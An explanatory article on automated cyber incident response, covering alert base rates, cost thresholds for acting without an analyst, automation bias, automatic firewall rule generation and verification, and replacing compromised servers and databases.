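A detector can classify almost every network session correctly and still produce mostly false alerts. A session is one continuous exchange between two machines. Suppose a company's network carries 1,000,000 sessions a day, 10 of them malicious, and the detector catches 99% of the malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would then produce about 1,000 false alerts a day and about 10 true ones.

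| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 10 | 999,990 |
| Share that triggers an alert | 99% | 0.1% |
| Alerts a day | 9.9 | about 1,000 |

The probability that an alert is real is 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1%. This is the base-rate problem, which arises because harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alerts than real ones. A system that blocked every session the detector flagged would interrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions a day to stop about 10 attacks.

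Even if the detector caught all 10 attacks, only about 1% of alerts would still be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of what it was.

A second check can have much the same effect. Suppose another detector examines only the flagged sessions, recognises 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless sessions. About 9 real alerts and 10 false ones remain, so the probability that an alert is real rises from 1% to 47%. A third check of the same quality would raise it to almost 99%. This is roughly why products such as Microsoft's combine several signals before acting, and how a company can claim 99% precision for containment when most raw alerts are false.

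The calculation is valid only if the checks' errors are independent. All three could flag a large backup at an unusual hour as data theft, and the second and third checks would then add very little.

### When acting beats waiting

Whether an accuracy of 1%, 47% or 99% is enough depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, D the additional damage an intruder does while the system waits for an analyst, and C the harm the action does when the alert is false. Assume for now that the analyst is always right.

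| | Alert is real | Alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | C |
| Wait for the analyst | D | 0 |

The zeros leave out costs that are the same either way. If the alert is real, for instance, the company pays for isolating the machine whether it happens now or later. On average, acting at once costs (1 − p) × C and waiting costs p × D. Acting is therefore better when

(1 − p) × C < p × D

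Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + D), which means that

p > C / (C + D)

In the first example, wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, while leaving a real intruder on it until an analyst is free costs $50,000. Isolating the laptop is therefore worthwhile if the probability that an alert is real exceeds 200 / 50,200, or 0.4%. About 1% of alerts from the detector above are real, so it is accurate enough to isolate laptops without an analyst's approval.

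Wrongly shutting down the payment gateway costs $500,000 in lost sales, and the damage from waiting is again $50,000. The threshold is 500,000 / 550,000, or 91%, so an alert that is 85% likely to be real should wait for the analyst. Whether automatic action is accurate enough therefore depends on which system it would shut down, even within one company using one detector.

The laptop result looks odd, and it is less secure than the formula makes it look. With 1,000 false alerts a day, the company would spend $200,000 a day on isolating laptops by mistake to avoid about $495,000 in damage. But C is the cost of one mistake on an ordinary day, and a system acting alone can make a great many at once. A help desk can't reconnect 1,000 laptops a day as cheaply per laptop as it can reconnect three. If the cost of each mistake rises to about $495, the gain disappears.

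D, the damage from waiting, depends on how long the analyst takes. Suppose the company gives its night analyst a working pager and authority to act, and D falls from $50,000 to $5,000. The threshold rises to 3.8% for the laptop and 99% for the gateway, so the detector's 1% alerts no longer justify isolating the laptop without a check. Faster approval therefore weakens the case for removing approval, and vendors of autonomous response have little incentive to mention this.

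The system could also take a milder action, such as blocking one suspicious outside address instead of shutting down the gateway. Suppose a wrong block costs $2,000 and a correct one prevents half the damage, or $25,000. The threshold is then 2,000 / 27,000, or about 7%. An alert too weak to justify shutting down the gateway may therefore justify blocking the address while the analyst investigates.

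The threshold depends on estimates of C and D, and D is usually harder to estimate because nobody knows what an intruder will do next. If waiting at the gateway could cost $5 million instead of $50,000, the threshold drops from 91% to 9%. A team that wants to automate an action can nearly always imagine an intruder bad enough to justify it. The estimates need to come from past incidents and outages as far as possible, and it helps if the people who bear the cost of wrong actions have a say in them. Rules for granting standing authorisation can build on the threshold but can't rely on it alone.

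### Analysts who approve too much

Real analysts fall short of the perfect one assumed earlier, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this habit automation bias.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

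Experts do better, but they still make many errors when given wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Neither experiment involved security analysts, and the radiologists might have misjudged some of those X-rays even without a suggestion, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a security operations centre. But an analyst judging a proposed firewall change at three in the morning is in a similar position, and probably has less time than the radiologists did.

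The formula can take this into account. Let a be the share of wrong proposals that the analyst approves. Waiting now costs p × D when the alert is real, as before, plus (1 − p) × a × C for the wrong actions that get through anyway. The threshold becomes

p > (1 − a) × C / ((1 − a) × C + D)

For an analyst who approves 60% of wrong proposals, the gateway threshold is 200,000 / 250,000, or 80%.

| Action | C | D | Threshold with a perfect analyst | Threshold if the analyst approves 60% of wrong proposals |
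|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% | 0.16% |
| Shut down the payment gateway | $500,000 | $50,000 | 91% | 80% |

With this analyst, acting at once is now cheaper than waiting when an alert at the gateway is 85% likely to be real. Acting at once costs $75,000 on average. Waiting costs $87,500, compared with $42,500 for the perfect analyst, because the company pays for the delay and then often shuts the gateway down by mistake anyway. If the analyst approves everything, like the one in the earlier example who clicks "approve" within two seconds, a is 1 and the threshold is zero.

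Analysts also make the opposite mistake of refusing actions that were needed, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Suppose this analyst also refuses 5% of correct proposals at the gateway, and each refusal lets the intruder do another $1 million of damage. That adds $50,000 to the average cost of waiting when an alert is real, which lowers the threshold from 80% to 67%.

This is a better argument for removing the analyst than speed is, because it holds even when the attack is slow. But it depends on how often the analyst makes mistakes, which the company can change. If the analyst approved only 20% of wrong proposals and refused no correct ones, waiting on the 85% alert would cost $57,500, and the approval step would be worth having again.

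One obvious change is to reduce the number of alerts analysts have to check. At 10 minutes each, the 1,010 daily alerts in the base-rate example would take about 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. A smaller team will start dismissing or approving alerts without reading them properly. If the company lets its software isolate laptops without approval, the analysts may have enough time to carefully read a proposal to shut down the payment gateway.

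## How a system rewrites firewall rules by itself

If the invented shop lets software block traffic without approval, the software has to turn an alert into a firewall rule, as the analyst and the network engineer did between 02:25 and 03:25. A single rule that denies all traffic would stop the intruder, but it would also stop the shop's business. It is harder to write a rule that stops the intruder and lets the business continue.

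The work runs in a loop that starts again with each new alert.

| Step | At the shop |
|---|---|
| Alert | A detector reports that the web server is contacting 203.0.113.50 |
| Choice of traffic | The system decides to block connections from the web server to that address |
| Choice of device | It picks a firewall that those connections cross |
| Generation | It writes the rule and gives it a place in the firewall's list |
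| Check | It compares the new list with the protected traffic |
| Installation | The firewall starts using the new list |
| Test | The system places a trial order and tries the blocked connection |
| Expiry | The rule lapses after a set time unless something renews it |

Which traffic the system blocks depends on how much detail the alert contains. A simple firewall describes traffic by five fields: the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the protocol, such as TCP. *A looping process for cyberattack mitigation* (Bringhenti, Pizzato and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at the Politecnico di Torino that copies these fields from the alert and treats any missing field as "any value", so a vaguer alert produces a broader block. If the shop's alert included the web server but no destination, the same method would block everything the server sends, including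 orders.

A firewall can deny only the traffic that crosses it, so in a larger network it matters which firewall the system changes. According to Help Net Security, Astelia's agent looks for choke points, which many routes share, because one rule there protects every vulnerable server behind it. A mistaken rule there can also affect every server behind it. A rule close to the compromised machine affects fewer machines, but the system may need several such rules if the compromised machine has several routes out.

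### Why the order of rules matters

Most firewalls check their rules from the top and apply only the first one that matches. If no rule matches, a default applies. The shop's firewall lists the example network's five rules as lines 1 to 5, in the same order, and denies everything else by default. Line 5 is the overly broad rule that lets the web server reach any address on port 443.

Suppose the system adds a rule at the top of the rule list that denies connections from the web server to 203.0.113.50. The intruder's program can no longer collect instructions from that address. Customers, orders, administrators and software updates are unaffected, because none of them need a connection from the web server to that address. This is about as good as an automatic response gets, but it only works until the intruder switches to another address.

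Now suppose the system adds the same rule at the bottom, below line 5. The intruder's connection matches line 5 first, so the firewall allows it and never applies the new rule. Engineers call such a rule "shadowed". A program can easily make this mistake because the usual command for adding a rule to iptables, the long-standing Linux firewall tool, puts the rule at the end of the list. The command succeeds and the rule appears in the list, so a system that checks only whether the rule exists would report that it had contained the intruder. A minute later the detector would raise the same alert, and the system might add a second useless copy of the rule.

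### When the attack and the business share a path

The third case starts with the two failed logins on the application server. The system concludes that the intruder is attacking the application server from the web server, so it puts a rule at the top of the list that denies traffic between them on port 8080. This stops the attack, but it also stops every order, because orders also go from the web server to the application server on that port. The attack and the orders match in all five fields, so no rule written in those fields can block the intruder without blocking customers.

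A general condition covers all three cases. Let A be the attack traffic and P the protected traffic, and let Before and After be the traffic that the firewall allows before and after the change. A change is admissible if

A ∩ After = ∅

P ∩ After = P ∩ Before

The symbol ∩ means the traffic that two sets share, and ∅ means no traffic. The first line requires the new rules to deny all attack traffic. The second requires them to treat all protected traffic as the old rules did.

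| Change | Denies all attack traffic | Leaves protected traffic as it was | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny 203.0.113.50, at the top | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deny 203.0.113.50, below line 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Deny the path to the application server | Yes | No | No |

If A and P overlap in traffic that the firewall currently allows, no admissible change exists. The first line requires the firewall to deny every packet in the overlap, and the second requires it to allow them. Better software can't resolve this conflict. The system can accept an outage, replace the compromised server with a clean one so that orders no longer come from a machine the intruder controls, or ask a person.

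The overlap depends on what the firewall can inspect. A web application firewall reads the content of requests and might distinguish a login attempt from an order, which would shrink the overlap. However, an intruder who controls the web server can also send requests that look like ordinary orders.

Under this condition, the system may freely change whether it allows or blocks traffic that belongs to neither set. At the shop, for example, it may block software updates for an hour, which is usually harmless.

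### Templates and language models

The simplest way to generate a rule is to fill in a template. An engineer writes "deny connections from [compromised machine] to [outside address] for one hour, at the top of the list", and the program fills the gaps from the alert. The result is as predictable as that of the blocking script described earlier, except for the values taken from the alert. If the alert lists the shop's card-payment company as the outside address, the template produces a valid rule that stops payments. A template should therefore include a list of addresses it must never block.

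A language model can write rules for situations that no template covers, but researchers have given such models only a small part of the job in the systems they have built. In *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025), an administrator describes the desired access in plain language, and the model turns the description into a form with fixed fields. An ordinary program then translates the form into commands for Palo Alto firewalls, so the same form always gives the same commands. The prototype checks the rule's structure, blocks overly broad rules such as "allow anything to reach anything", and runs the result through a simulator.

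None of these checks would necessarily catch the shop's third case. The simulator checks the configuration's syntax and whether the things it refers to exist, and the rule that stops orders passes both tests. The rule also allows less than before, so a tool that guards against careless permissions may not flag it. Such a tool suits an administrator opening access for a new service, but a system responding to an intruder mostly denies traffic and needs a check against denying too much.

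Language models also have to translate names into addresses. "The web server" means 10.0.1.10 at the shop but a different address on another network, and a model that doesn't have the network's addresses may produce a plausible one that belongs to another machine. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) describes a system called Xumi that gives the model an up-to-date table of the network's names and addresses. Xumi also puts the model's interpretation into an intermediate form and generates rules only after that form is approved.

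Both systems begin with a request a person wrote. In zero-human remediation, an LLM agent would have to decide what the alert meant and write the request itself, and nobody would read it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that researchers had built agents that could act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. The fixed translation step helps limit an agent's authority, because the model can produce only what the form can express.

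### Letting a solver find the rules

Templates and language models propose a rule that something else must then check. In constraint solving, an engineer instead writes down what the finished rules must achieve, and a program called a solver searches for rules that meet every requirement. If no such rules exist, the solver can often prove it.

The most complete example is *Autonomous Attack Mitigation Through Firewall Reconfiguration* (Bringhenti, Pizzato and colleagues, 2025), from the Politecnico di Torino, which sets out a full method for recalculating the rules of several firewalls after an alert. A person provides two inputs at the start and, by design, nothing afterwards. The first is a map of the network, including the existing firewalls and any devices that alter traffic on its way, such as those that translate addresses. The second is a list of requirements, each specifying that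 certain traffic must be blocked from arriving (isolation) or must be able to arrive (reachability). The method does not guarantee how traffic that no requirement covers will be handled.

When a detector logs an alert, the system extracts the five fields and traces the traffic back to its original source and forward to its final destination. It does this because an address translator may have replaced the real source address with its own, and blocking the translator would cut off everyone behind it. The system then adds an isolation requirement for each suspicious flow.

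When a new denial conflicts with an old permission, the system always applies the denial. In the researchers' example, an old requirement allows TCP traffic to ports 50,800 to 50,900, and an alert reports an attack on port 50,900. The system narrows the permission to ports 50,800 to 50,899. If a new denial covers an old permission completely, the system removes the permission from the list.

The system next works out which parts of the network it may change. For each new isolation requirement, it examines every path the traffic could take. If a firewall on a path already blocks the traffic, the system leaves that path alone. Otherwise, it allows changes at every position along the path. Everything else stays fixed, so the solver has fewer possibilities to search.

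The solver then receives hard constraints, which it must satisfy, and soft constraints, which it should satisfy where it can. For a requirement r, let F(r) be the set of flows that r covers, each flow being one kind of traffic on one path. The hard constraints are:

- **Isolation:** for every flow in F(r), at least one firewall on its path denies it.
- **Reachability:** for at least one flow in F(r), no firewall on its path denies it.

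Isolation has to block every path because an intruder needs only one, while reachability requires only one open path for a legitimate user. Read literally, though, the reachability condition could be met for a large group of machines even if some of them were cut off. Listing important connections one by one would be safer.

Each soft constraint has a weight, and among the solutions that satisfy every hard constraint, the solver chooses the one whose satisfied soft constraints have the highest total weight. Leaving out a firewall or rule adds to the total, and leaving out a new one adds more than leaving out an existing one. Suppose not adding a new firewall is worth 2 points and not using an existing one is worth 1. If either firewall could block the attack, the solver reuses the existing one because that loses 1 point instead of 2. Reusing it is also faster, because starting a new virtual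 firewall takes time.

This type of problem is called maximum satisfiability modulo theories, or MaxSMT. The researchers solve it with Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. *Firewall Regulatory Networks for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses a related kind of solver for firewalls that reconfigure themselves, but aims for a provable balance between usability and the risk an organisation is willing to accept.

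### A port scan in Turin

In the 2024 paper, the researchers tested the loop on a small virtual network with two firewalls. A machine at 136.10.0.2 sent 25 connection requests to different ports on a machine at 120.48.0.2, as an attacker does when looking for services to exploit. The researchers had set the detector to report a scan once it counted 20 such requests from one source within 60 seconds.

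One firewall had been allowing the scanner's whole group of addresses to reach the target. After the alert, the system rewrote one of its rules:

| Line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow 136.10.0.* to reach 120.48.0.2 over TCP | Allow 136.10.0.3 to reach 120.48.0.2 over TCP |
| 2 | Allow 136.10.0.3 to reach 42.105.2.2 on TCP port 32456 | Unchanged |
| 3 | Allow replies from that port to 136.10.0.3 | Unchanged |
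| Default | Deny everything else | Unchanged |

The system narrowed a permission instead of adding a denial, so it could not put a denial too low in the list. The method assumes that no two rules in a firewall overlap, so a packet matches at most one rule and the order of the rules doesn't matter. At the shop, the system would have to replace line 5 with permissions for all the addresses below 203.0.113.50 and all those above it, which is tedious to do by hand but easy to automate.

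The solver takes about 4 seconds to recalculate the rules when 10% to 20% of 30 requirements change, and the other three programs in the loop take less than a second each. The whole calculation, from log entry to new commands, therefore takes under 7 seconds, compared with 85 minutes for the shop's night team. This is also shorter than the 27-second breakout CrowdStrike recorded, but it doesn't include the time the detector takes to notice the attack.

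Besides a small network with 30 requirements, Bringhenti and colleagues tested artificial networks with 200 to 500 requirements and 40 to 100 endpoints. When 70% of the requirements stayed the same, recalculating only the affected parts took about 60% less time than starting from scratch. The saving was larger when fewer requirements changed, which suits incident response because one alert rarely affects much of a network. The researchers were still working on tests with larger, real networks.

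The solver proves that the new rules meet every requirement on the merged list, if the map of the network is correct. The proof doesn't cover requirements that the merging step deletes. In the third case, the new denial would delete the requirement that the web server can reach the application server. The solver would then find rules that satisfy the shortened list, and the shop would receive no orders even though the rules had been proven correct.

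Engineers could change this by marking protected traffic as permanent, so that a new denial can't remove it. When the attack and the orders share a path, the solver would then correctly report that no solution exists. The system could respond by calling a person or starting a replacement, but the intruder's path would stay open until the person acts or the replacement takes effect.

### Checking a rule before it takes effect

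Other tools check rules they didn't generate. Batfish, one of the best known, is an open-source program that reads configuration files and calculates how the network would behave. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the paper that introduced it, argues that analysing snapshots of a running network can't prevent errors, because the harmful rule is already in force. Batfish analyses the planned configuration, so an automatic system can reject a harmful rule before it takes effect.

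The five fields take up 104 bits in the older and still common version of internet addressing, which gives about 2 × 10^31 combinations, too many to test one at a time. Batfish's *Provably safe ACL and firewall rule changes* describes a three-step check that searches large sets of packets together for any that the firewall would allow or deny. The shop could use this check to find out whether the current rules let the web server reach 203.0.113.50, whether the new rules block that, and whether they affect any other traffic.

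With the denial at the bottom of the list, the check would find that the web server can still reach the address. Batfish can also test whether every line in a list matches at least some packets, which directly reveals a shadowed rule. It can also identify the line that allowed or blocked a given packet. A system could use that information to move the rule up and try again.

In the third case, if the system states that it intends to block the web server's path to the application server, the new rule does exactly that and affects nothing else. A check for damage to other traffic would pass, because the orders are part of the traffic the system meant to block. The system therefore has to check separately that every protected connection still works. Batfish can compare which machines can reach each other before and after a change, but an engineer still has to specify which differences are unacceptable.

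A checking tool can be wrong too. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) lists reasons such tools fail in practice: they don't support all the features of real firewalls, they struggle with large rule lists, their query languages can be harder than the firewall's own, and nobody can be sure their answers are right. The paper's own tool for iptables translates complicated real-world rules into a simpler model and comes with a computer-checkable proof of its correctness.

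### What a proof leaves out

A proof about firewall rules assumes that the alert is correct, so after a false positive, the system will generate a rule that provably blocks harmless traffic. An intruder could trigger such an alert on purpose. Bringhenti and colleagues rely on an administrator to watch the process and correct false positives, which brings back some of the human work that the loop was meant to remove.

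The list of protected traffic can also be incomplete. Suppose the shop's web server contacts the card-payment company through line 5, whose stated purpose is software updates, and nobody has listed this connection as protected. If a system narrowed line 5 to the update sites, the change would count as admissible but would stop every payment. The shop could build its list by recording a few months of traffic, but the list would then miss a connection used only for the annual accounts, and it might include the intruder's connections as normal business.

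Errors can also occur after the proof. The Turin system proves its result for rules in a general format, then translates them into commands for a particular firewall. In the script printed in the 2024 paper, the command meant to preserve access for the innocent machine at 136.10.0.3 has the word ACCEPT where iptables requires a port number. The command would fail as printed, and the default would block that machine too. This is probably a misprint, but the test the researchers report was to repeat the scan and check that it failed, which it would have done either way. A trial connection from the innocent machine would have shown whether the command worked.

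### Connections that are already open

The shop's list contains no rules for replies because its firewall is stateful, meaning it tracks which connections are open. It normally checks only the first packet of a connection against the rules. If the rules allow that packet, the firewall lets later packets in the same connection through in both directions.

A new denial may leave an open session running. If the intruder's program makes a new connection to 203.0.113.50 every minute, a rule at the top of the list stops it within a minute. But if the intruder is typing commands over a session open since midnight, the rule may do nothing until that session ends, which could take hours. The system therefore also has to delete the session from the firewall's memory. It should delete only the sessions that match the new denial, since clearing all of them could interrupt customers halfway through an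 order.

The script from Turin avoids the problem because its rules check every packet, whether or not it belongs to an open connection. The new rules therefore cut off an existing session at once, but the firewall needs separate rules for replies, such as line 3 in the port-scan example.

That script also has a weakness during installation, when it deletes all the firewall's existing rules before adding the new ones one by one. Because the firewall denies traffic by default, it briefly blocks everything, including traffic unrelated to the attack. With the same procedure, a firewall that allows traffic by default would briefly let everything through. Linux can avoid both problems by loading a complete set of rules in one step.

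### Updating several firewalls in turn

No single command can change several firewalls at exactly the same moment, so the network passes through intermediate states that nobody designed. Bringhenti and Valenza (2022), in *Optimizing distributed firewall reconfiguration transients*, show how the order of the changes determines what goes wrong in those states. In their example, an attacker has taken over a database server, and another machine holds a copy of the database. The defenders need to put a new firewall in front of the compromised server, remove the one that shields the copy, and update two more so that other machines can use the copy.

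The final firewall rules are the same whether the system first isolates the compromised server or first opens access to the copy of the database. Isolating the server first cuts the attacker off immediately, but nobody can use the database until the remaining steps are finished. Opening access to the copy first gives some users their database back sooner, but leaves the attacker more time to spread.

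The gap can last for minutes. Bringhenti and Valenza estimate that an update of 20 steps, each of which starts a virtual machine, would take around 100 seconds with OpenStack, a widely used system for running virtual machines, and more than ten minutes with the management software Open Source MANO. Changing rules on firewalls that are already running is usually much faster, which is another reason to prefer it during an attack.

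Their program, FATO, uses a MaxSMT solver to choose the order. An administrator can give priority to isolation or to service, and can mark requirements as persistent, which means they must hold in every intermediate state. If no order satisfies the persistent requirements, FATO reports this instead of choosing the least bad one. For the shop, administrators' access to the servers would be an obvious persistent requirement, because without it nobody could repair a failed update.

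### Undoing a rule unless a test confirms it

Network engineers have long had a safeguard against locking themselves out of a remote device. The device restores its old configuration unless the engineer confirms the new one within a set time. A command on Juniper's network devices, for instance, allows ten minutes by default. If the change cuts the engineer's connection, no confirmation arrives and the device restores the old configuration.

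An automatic system can use the same method, with a test in place of the engineer. At the shop it could work as follows:

1. Save the present rules on the firewall.
2. Start a timer on the firewall that will restore them in two minutes.
3. Install the new rules and delete any open sessions that they deny.
4. Place a trial order, log in from the administrators' machine and try to reach 203.0.113.50 from the web server.
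5. Cancel the timer if the order and the login succeed and the last connection fails.

The rollback timer has to run on the firewall. If it ran on the machine that controls the response, a bad rule could cut that machine off and the command would never arrive. The tests also have to open new connections. On a stateful firewall, an administrator who logged in before the change may stay connected even though the new rules would refuse the next login, so a test over the old connection would miss the fault.

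In the third case, the trial order would fail and the shop would lose about two minutes of orders instead of a night's worth. But the rollback would also reopen the intruder's path to the application server. A failed test should therefore trigger a further response, such as a narrower rule or an urgent call to the analyst. Otherwise, the system may install and remove the same rule all night. A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the rule. If the trial order includes a card payment and the payment company is down for maintenance, the timer would remove a good rule.

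Passing the test shows only that the tested connections work at that moment. A rule that breaks the Sunday backup will pass a test run on a Tuesday. This is one reason to give each automatic rule an expiry time, even if it passes. Another is that old blocks pile up, and an address that an intruder rented this month may belong to a legitimate company next year. Bringhenti and colleagues leave unblocking ports after an attack to future work, so their loop can add restrictions but has no step to remove them.

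The expiry time is hard to choose because a block can end before the incident does. If the shop's system had blocked 203.0.113.50 at 02:00 for one hour, the block would have ended at 03:00, while the analyst was still waiting for the head of operations to approve a stronger response. The intruder would have had the connection back for 25 minutes, until the engineer changed the rules. It would be better for the system to renew the block automatically until someone closes the incident.

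## How a system replaces a compromised environment by itself

When no firewall rule can block the intruder's traffic without also blocking orders, the example shop needs a server that the intruder doesn't control. A replacement environment is a newly built copy of a server or group of servers that takes over from the compromised original.

With infrastructure as code, a system can build a copy of the environment in minutes, so a replacement is more likely to fail in the steps before or after the build.

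### The replacement sequence

Software builds a new server from an image, a file that contains a complete disk with the operating system and programs already installed. The table shows every step of the sequence for the shop's web server.

| Step | At the shop | If the system skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the old server | Cut it off from everything except the administrators' machine | The intruder can move to another machine during the build |
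| Save the evidence | Copy the memory, then the disk | Nobody can establish how the intruder got in |
| Build from a trusted image | Start a new web server | The new server may contain the intruder's program |
| Close the flaw | Patch the web software | The intruder breaks in again the same way |
| Change credentials | Replace the password for the application server | The intruder logs in without needing the flaw |
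| Restore data | Nothing for the web server, but all the orders for the database | The shop reopens without its records |
| Test | Place a trial order | Customers discover the faults |
| Move traffic | Send customers to the new server | The shop stays closed |
| Keep the old copy | Leave the old server isolated but intact | A false alarm or a forgotten file becomes a permanent loss |

Some steps can overlap. The system can start building the replacement server as soon as the alert arrives, because building it doesn't touch the old server. If the alert was false, the system can discard the replacement, and the shop would pay only for a few minutes of computing.

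The system must isolate the compromised server before replacing its credentials, the passwords and keys that machines use to log in to each other. If the system puts a new password on the old server while the intruder is still connected, the intruder can read that one too. The application server must also start refusing the old password, a step the system could easily omit if its procedure covers only the machine it is building.

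An image is trustworthy only if the intruder never had a chance to change it. To check that nobody has altered the image since the shop stored it, the system can calculate the image's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with one stored out of the web server's reach. But if the shop made the image by copying the running server when the intruder was already there, the fingerprint will still match, so it is safer to build the image from the original installation files.

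Restoring a machine from a clean image isn't always enough. Nelson and colleagues note in their guide for NIST, the US standards institute, that a very sophisticated intrusion may also require new hardware. Other machines can also reinfect a clean one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers a dormant compromise among a company's AI agents, says responders should stop restored machines from re-synchronising with each other.

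Before sending customers to the replacement environment, the system should place a test order, check that the application server rejects the old password, and repeat the intruder's original request to confirm that it fails. In the framework built by Gao and colleagues, the agent that writes the commands for each recovery action also writes commands to verify the result.

If the replacement server fails a test, the system can't return to the old server the way engineers return to the previous version after a failed software update, because the intruder controls the old server. Customers can go back to it only if the alert turns out to be false. Otherwise, the system needs a second clean copy or a notice that the shop is closed.

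### Saving the evidence

Replacing a compromised machine can ease the conflict between investigating an attack and reopening quickly. NIST advises responders to balance quick recovery against a more thorough investigation. On the night described earlier, the shop's team spent 50 minutes copying the web server's memory and disk, and customers had to wait because the team planned to reuse that machine. With a new machine, the shop can reopen while an investigator examines the old one.

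However, automation can destroy evidence before anyone knows it exists. Many cloud systems regularly check whether each server is responding, and they delete and replace any server that isn't. If the response system isolates the web server, those checks fail, and the cloud system may delete the server before anyone has copied its memory. The response system therefore has to remove the server from the automatically managed group before isolating it.

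Cloud platforms can usually copy a virtual disk from outside the server. Memory is harder to copy, because the copying program often has to run on the compromised machine. A disk copy alone, like the one in the ransomware example, would miss a malicious program that exists only in memory.

Losing evidence also makes the later steps less effective. The shop's team needed until 06:00 to find the flaw in the web software and learn that the intruder had read a password. Without logs or copies, a system would have to patch everything it could and change every password the server might have held. Changing too many passwords is tedious but fairly safe if the system has a record of where each one is used, while guessing which flaw to close is much less reliable.

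The investigation also has to cover machines that seem unaffected. NIST warns that a superficial search of other possible targets may let the incident continue on those machines indefinitely. A system that replaces the web server and ends its investigation could miss an intruder who moved to the application server an hour earlier.

### A clean server with the same flaw

Suppose the system builds a new web server in 8 minutes but installs the same flawed web software. The intruder retakes the server 5 minutes after it goes into service, and the detector raises an alert 3 minutes later. The system isolates the server at once and builds another.

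| Phase | Minutes | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Shop closed while the system builds | 8 | 50% |
| Clean server in service | 5 | 31% |
| Intruder in control, no alert yet | 3 | 19% |

The server is clean for only 5 minutes in every 16. The system would complete 90 replacements a day, and a log that records whether the new server started would show all of them as successful.

If b is the time to build, c the time the server stays clean and d the time to detect the intruder, the clean share is

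c / (b + c + d)

A faster build has limited benefit because it also gives the intruder more time in control. If building took no time, the server would be clean for 5 minutes in every 8, or about 63% of the time. The intruder would control it for the other 3 minutes, or 38% of the time instead of 19%, because the shop would never be closed for a rebuild. On each visit, the intruder could also read the password that the system has just changed.

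Closing the flaw makes c much longer, and even a partial fix can help a lot. If a filter that recognises the intruder's request kept the server clean for a day at a time, the clean share would rise to 1,440 of every 1,451 minutes, or over 99%.

The system may not know which flaw the intruder used. It can still install all available updates during the build, which works if the flaw has a patch. It can also switch off a feature that the logs link to the intrusion. Language models might eventually do the investigation, but *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on compromised servers and found that none fully detected and repaired the problems on any server.

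A limit on repeated replacements is easy to add. If the intruder retakes a new server within an hour, the system should stop rebuilding it, leave it isolated and call someone. The shop would lose orders, as it probably would anyway, but the intruder would stop getting new passwords.

### Why databases are harder

The shop's web server holds no records of its own, so two copies can run side by side and either can serve the next customer. Engineers often find that such a server holds other data, such as shopping baskets in its memory or pictures that customers have uploaded. If the shop moves that data elsewhere beforehand, it can replace the server without losing anything.

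Software can't recreate a database's contents from an image. The original database and its replacement also diverge as soon as either accepts a new order. The system has to choose which point in time to restore, and any choice can lose good data or bring back bad data.

Suppose an intruder enters the database at 02:10 and the detector flags the intrusion at 02:50. The shop takes 300 orders a minute, and its latest snapshot dates from 02:00. Restoring the snapshot removes everything the intruder did, but it also discards the 15,000 orders placed in the 50 minutes since. Customers have already paid for these orders, and the shop would have no record of what to send them.

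Customers placed 3,000 of those orders before the intruder got in. Some databases can save most of these because they keep a continuous log of changes as well as snapshots. Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses, offers "point-in-time recovery", which can restore a database to any moment the log covers. Restoring to 02:09 would discard 12,300 orders instead of 15,000. If the team has kept a copy of the damaged database, it might then recover many of the rest by checking that copy against the payment company's records.

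All this assumes that the time of the intrusion is known, but the system has a reliable record only of when the alert arrived. A simple rule such as "restore the latest snapshot from before the alert" selects the right snapshot here only by chance. If the shop took snapshots every half hour, the rule would select the 02:30 snapshot, which would contain 20 minutes of the intruder's changes.

If the intruder actually entered three days earlier, restoring the 02:00 snapshot would lose 15,000 orders and bring back a database that the intruder had already altered, perhaps by adding an administrator account. Going back three days instead would discard about 1.3 million orders at the same rate, so a person should be involved in the choice.

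Restoring the data may also be unnecessary. If the intruder only read the database, the orders are still correct, and the shop can keep them while replacing the server and its passwords. If the intruder changed 40 delivery addresses, correcting those 40 is better than restoring the whole database. NIST recommends weighing precision along with speed and reliability, for example when choosing between restoring only the affected files and restoring all of them. Selective repairs need a reliable record of what the intruder changed, which the intruder may have tried to erase.

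When a customer restores a volume backup on Railway, the platform keeps the previous disk but removes all backups newer than the restored one. A system that tried backups one after another, starting with the oldest, would therefore lose all the others on its first attempt.

### Replacing servers on a schedule

A system that waits for an alert can't respond to an intrusion that nobody detects. In the 2000s, researchers at George Mason University developed self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT), which needs no detector because it replaces servers on a timer.

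Huang and Sood's US patent *Self-cleansing system* (2009) describes an active system with at least one inactive system ready to replace it. Nagarajan and Sood (2014), in *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, explain how this works with several virtual copies of a server. After a copy has been exposed to the internet for a set time, the system takes it offline, shuts it down and loads a clean image. Another copy replaces it so that customers notice no interruption. In their illustration, five copies serve customers while the system cleans three others.

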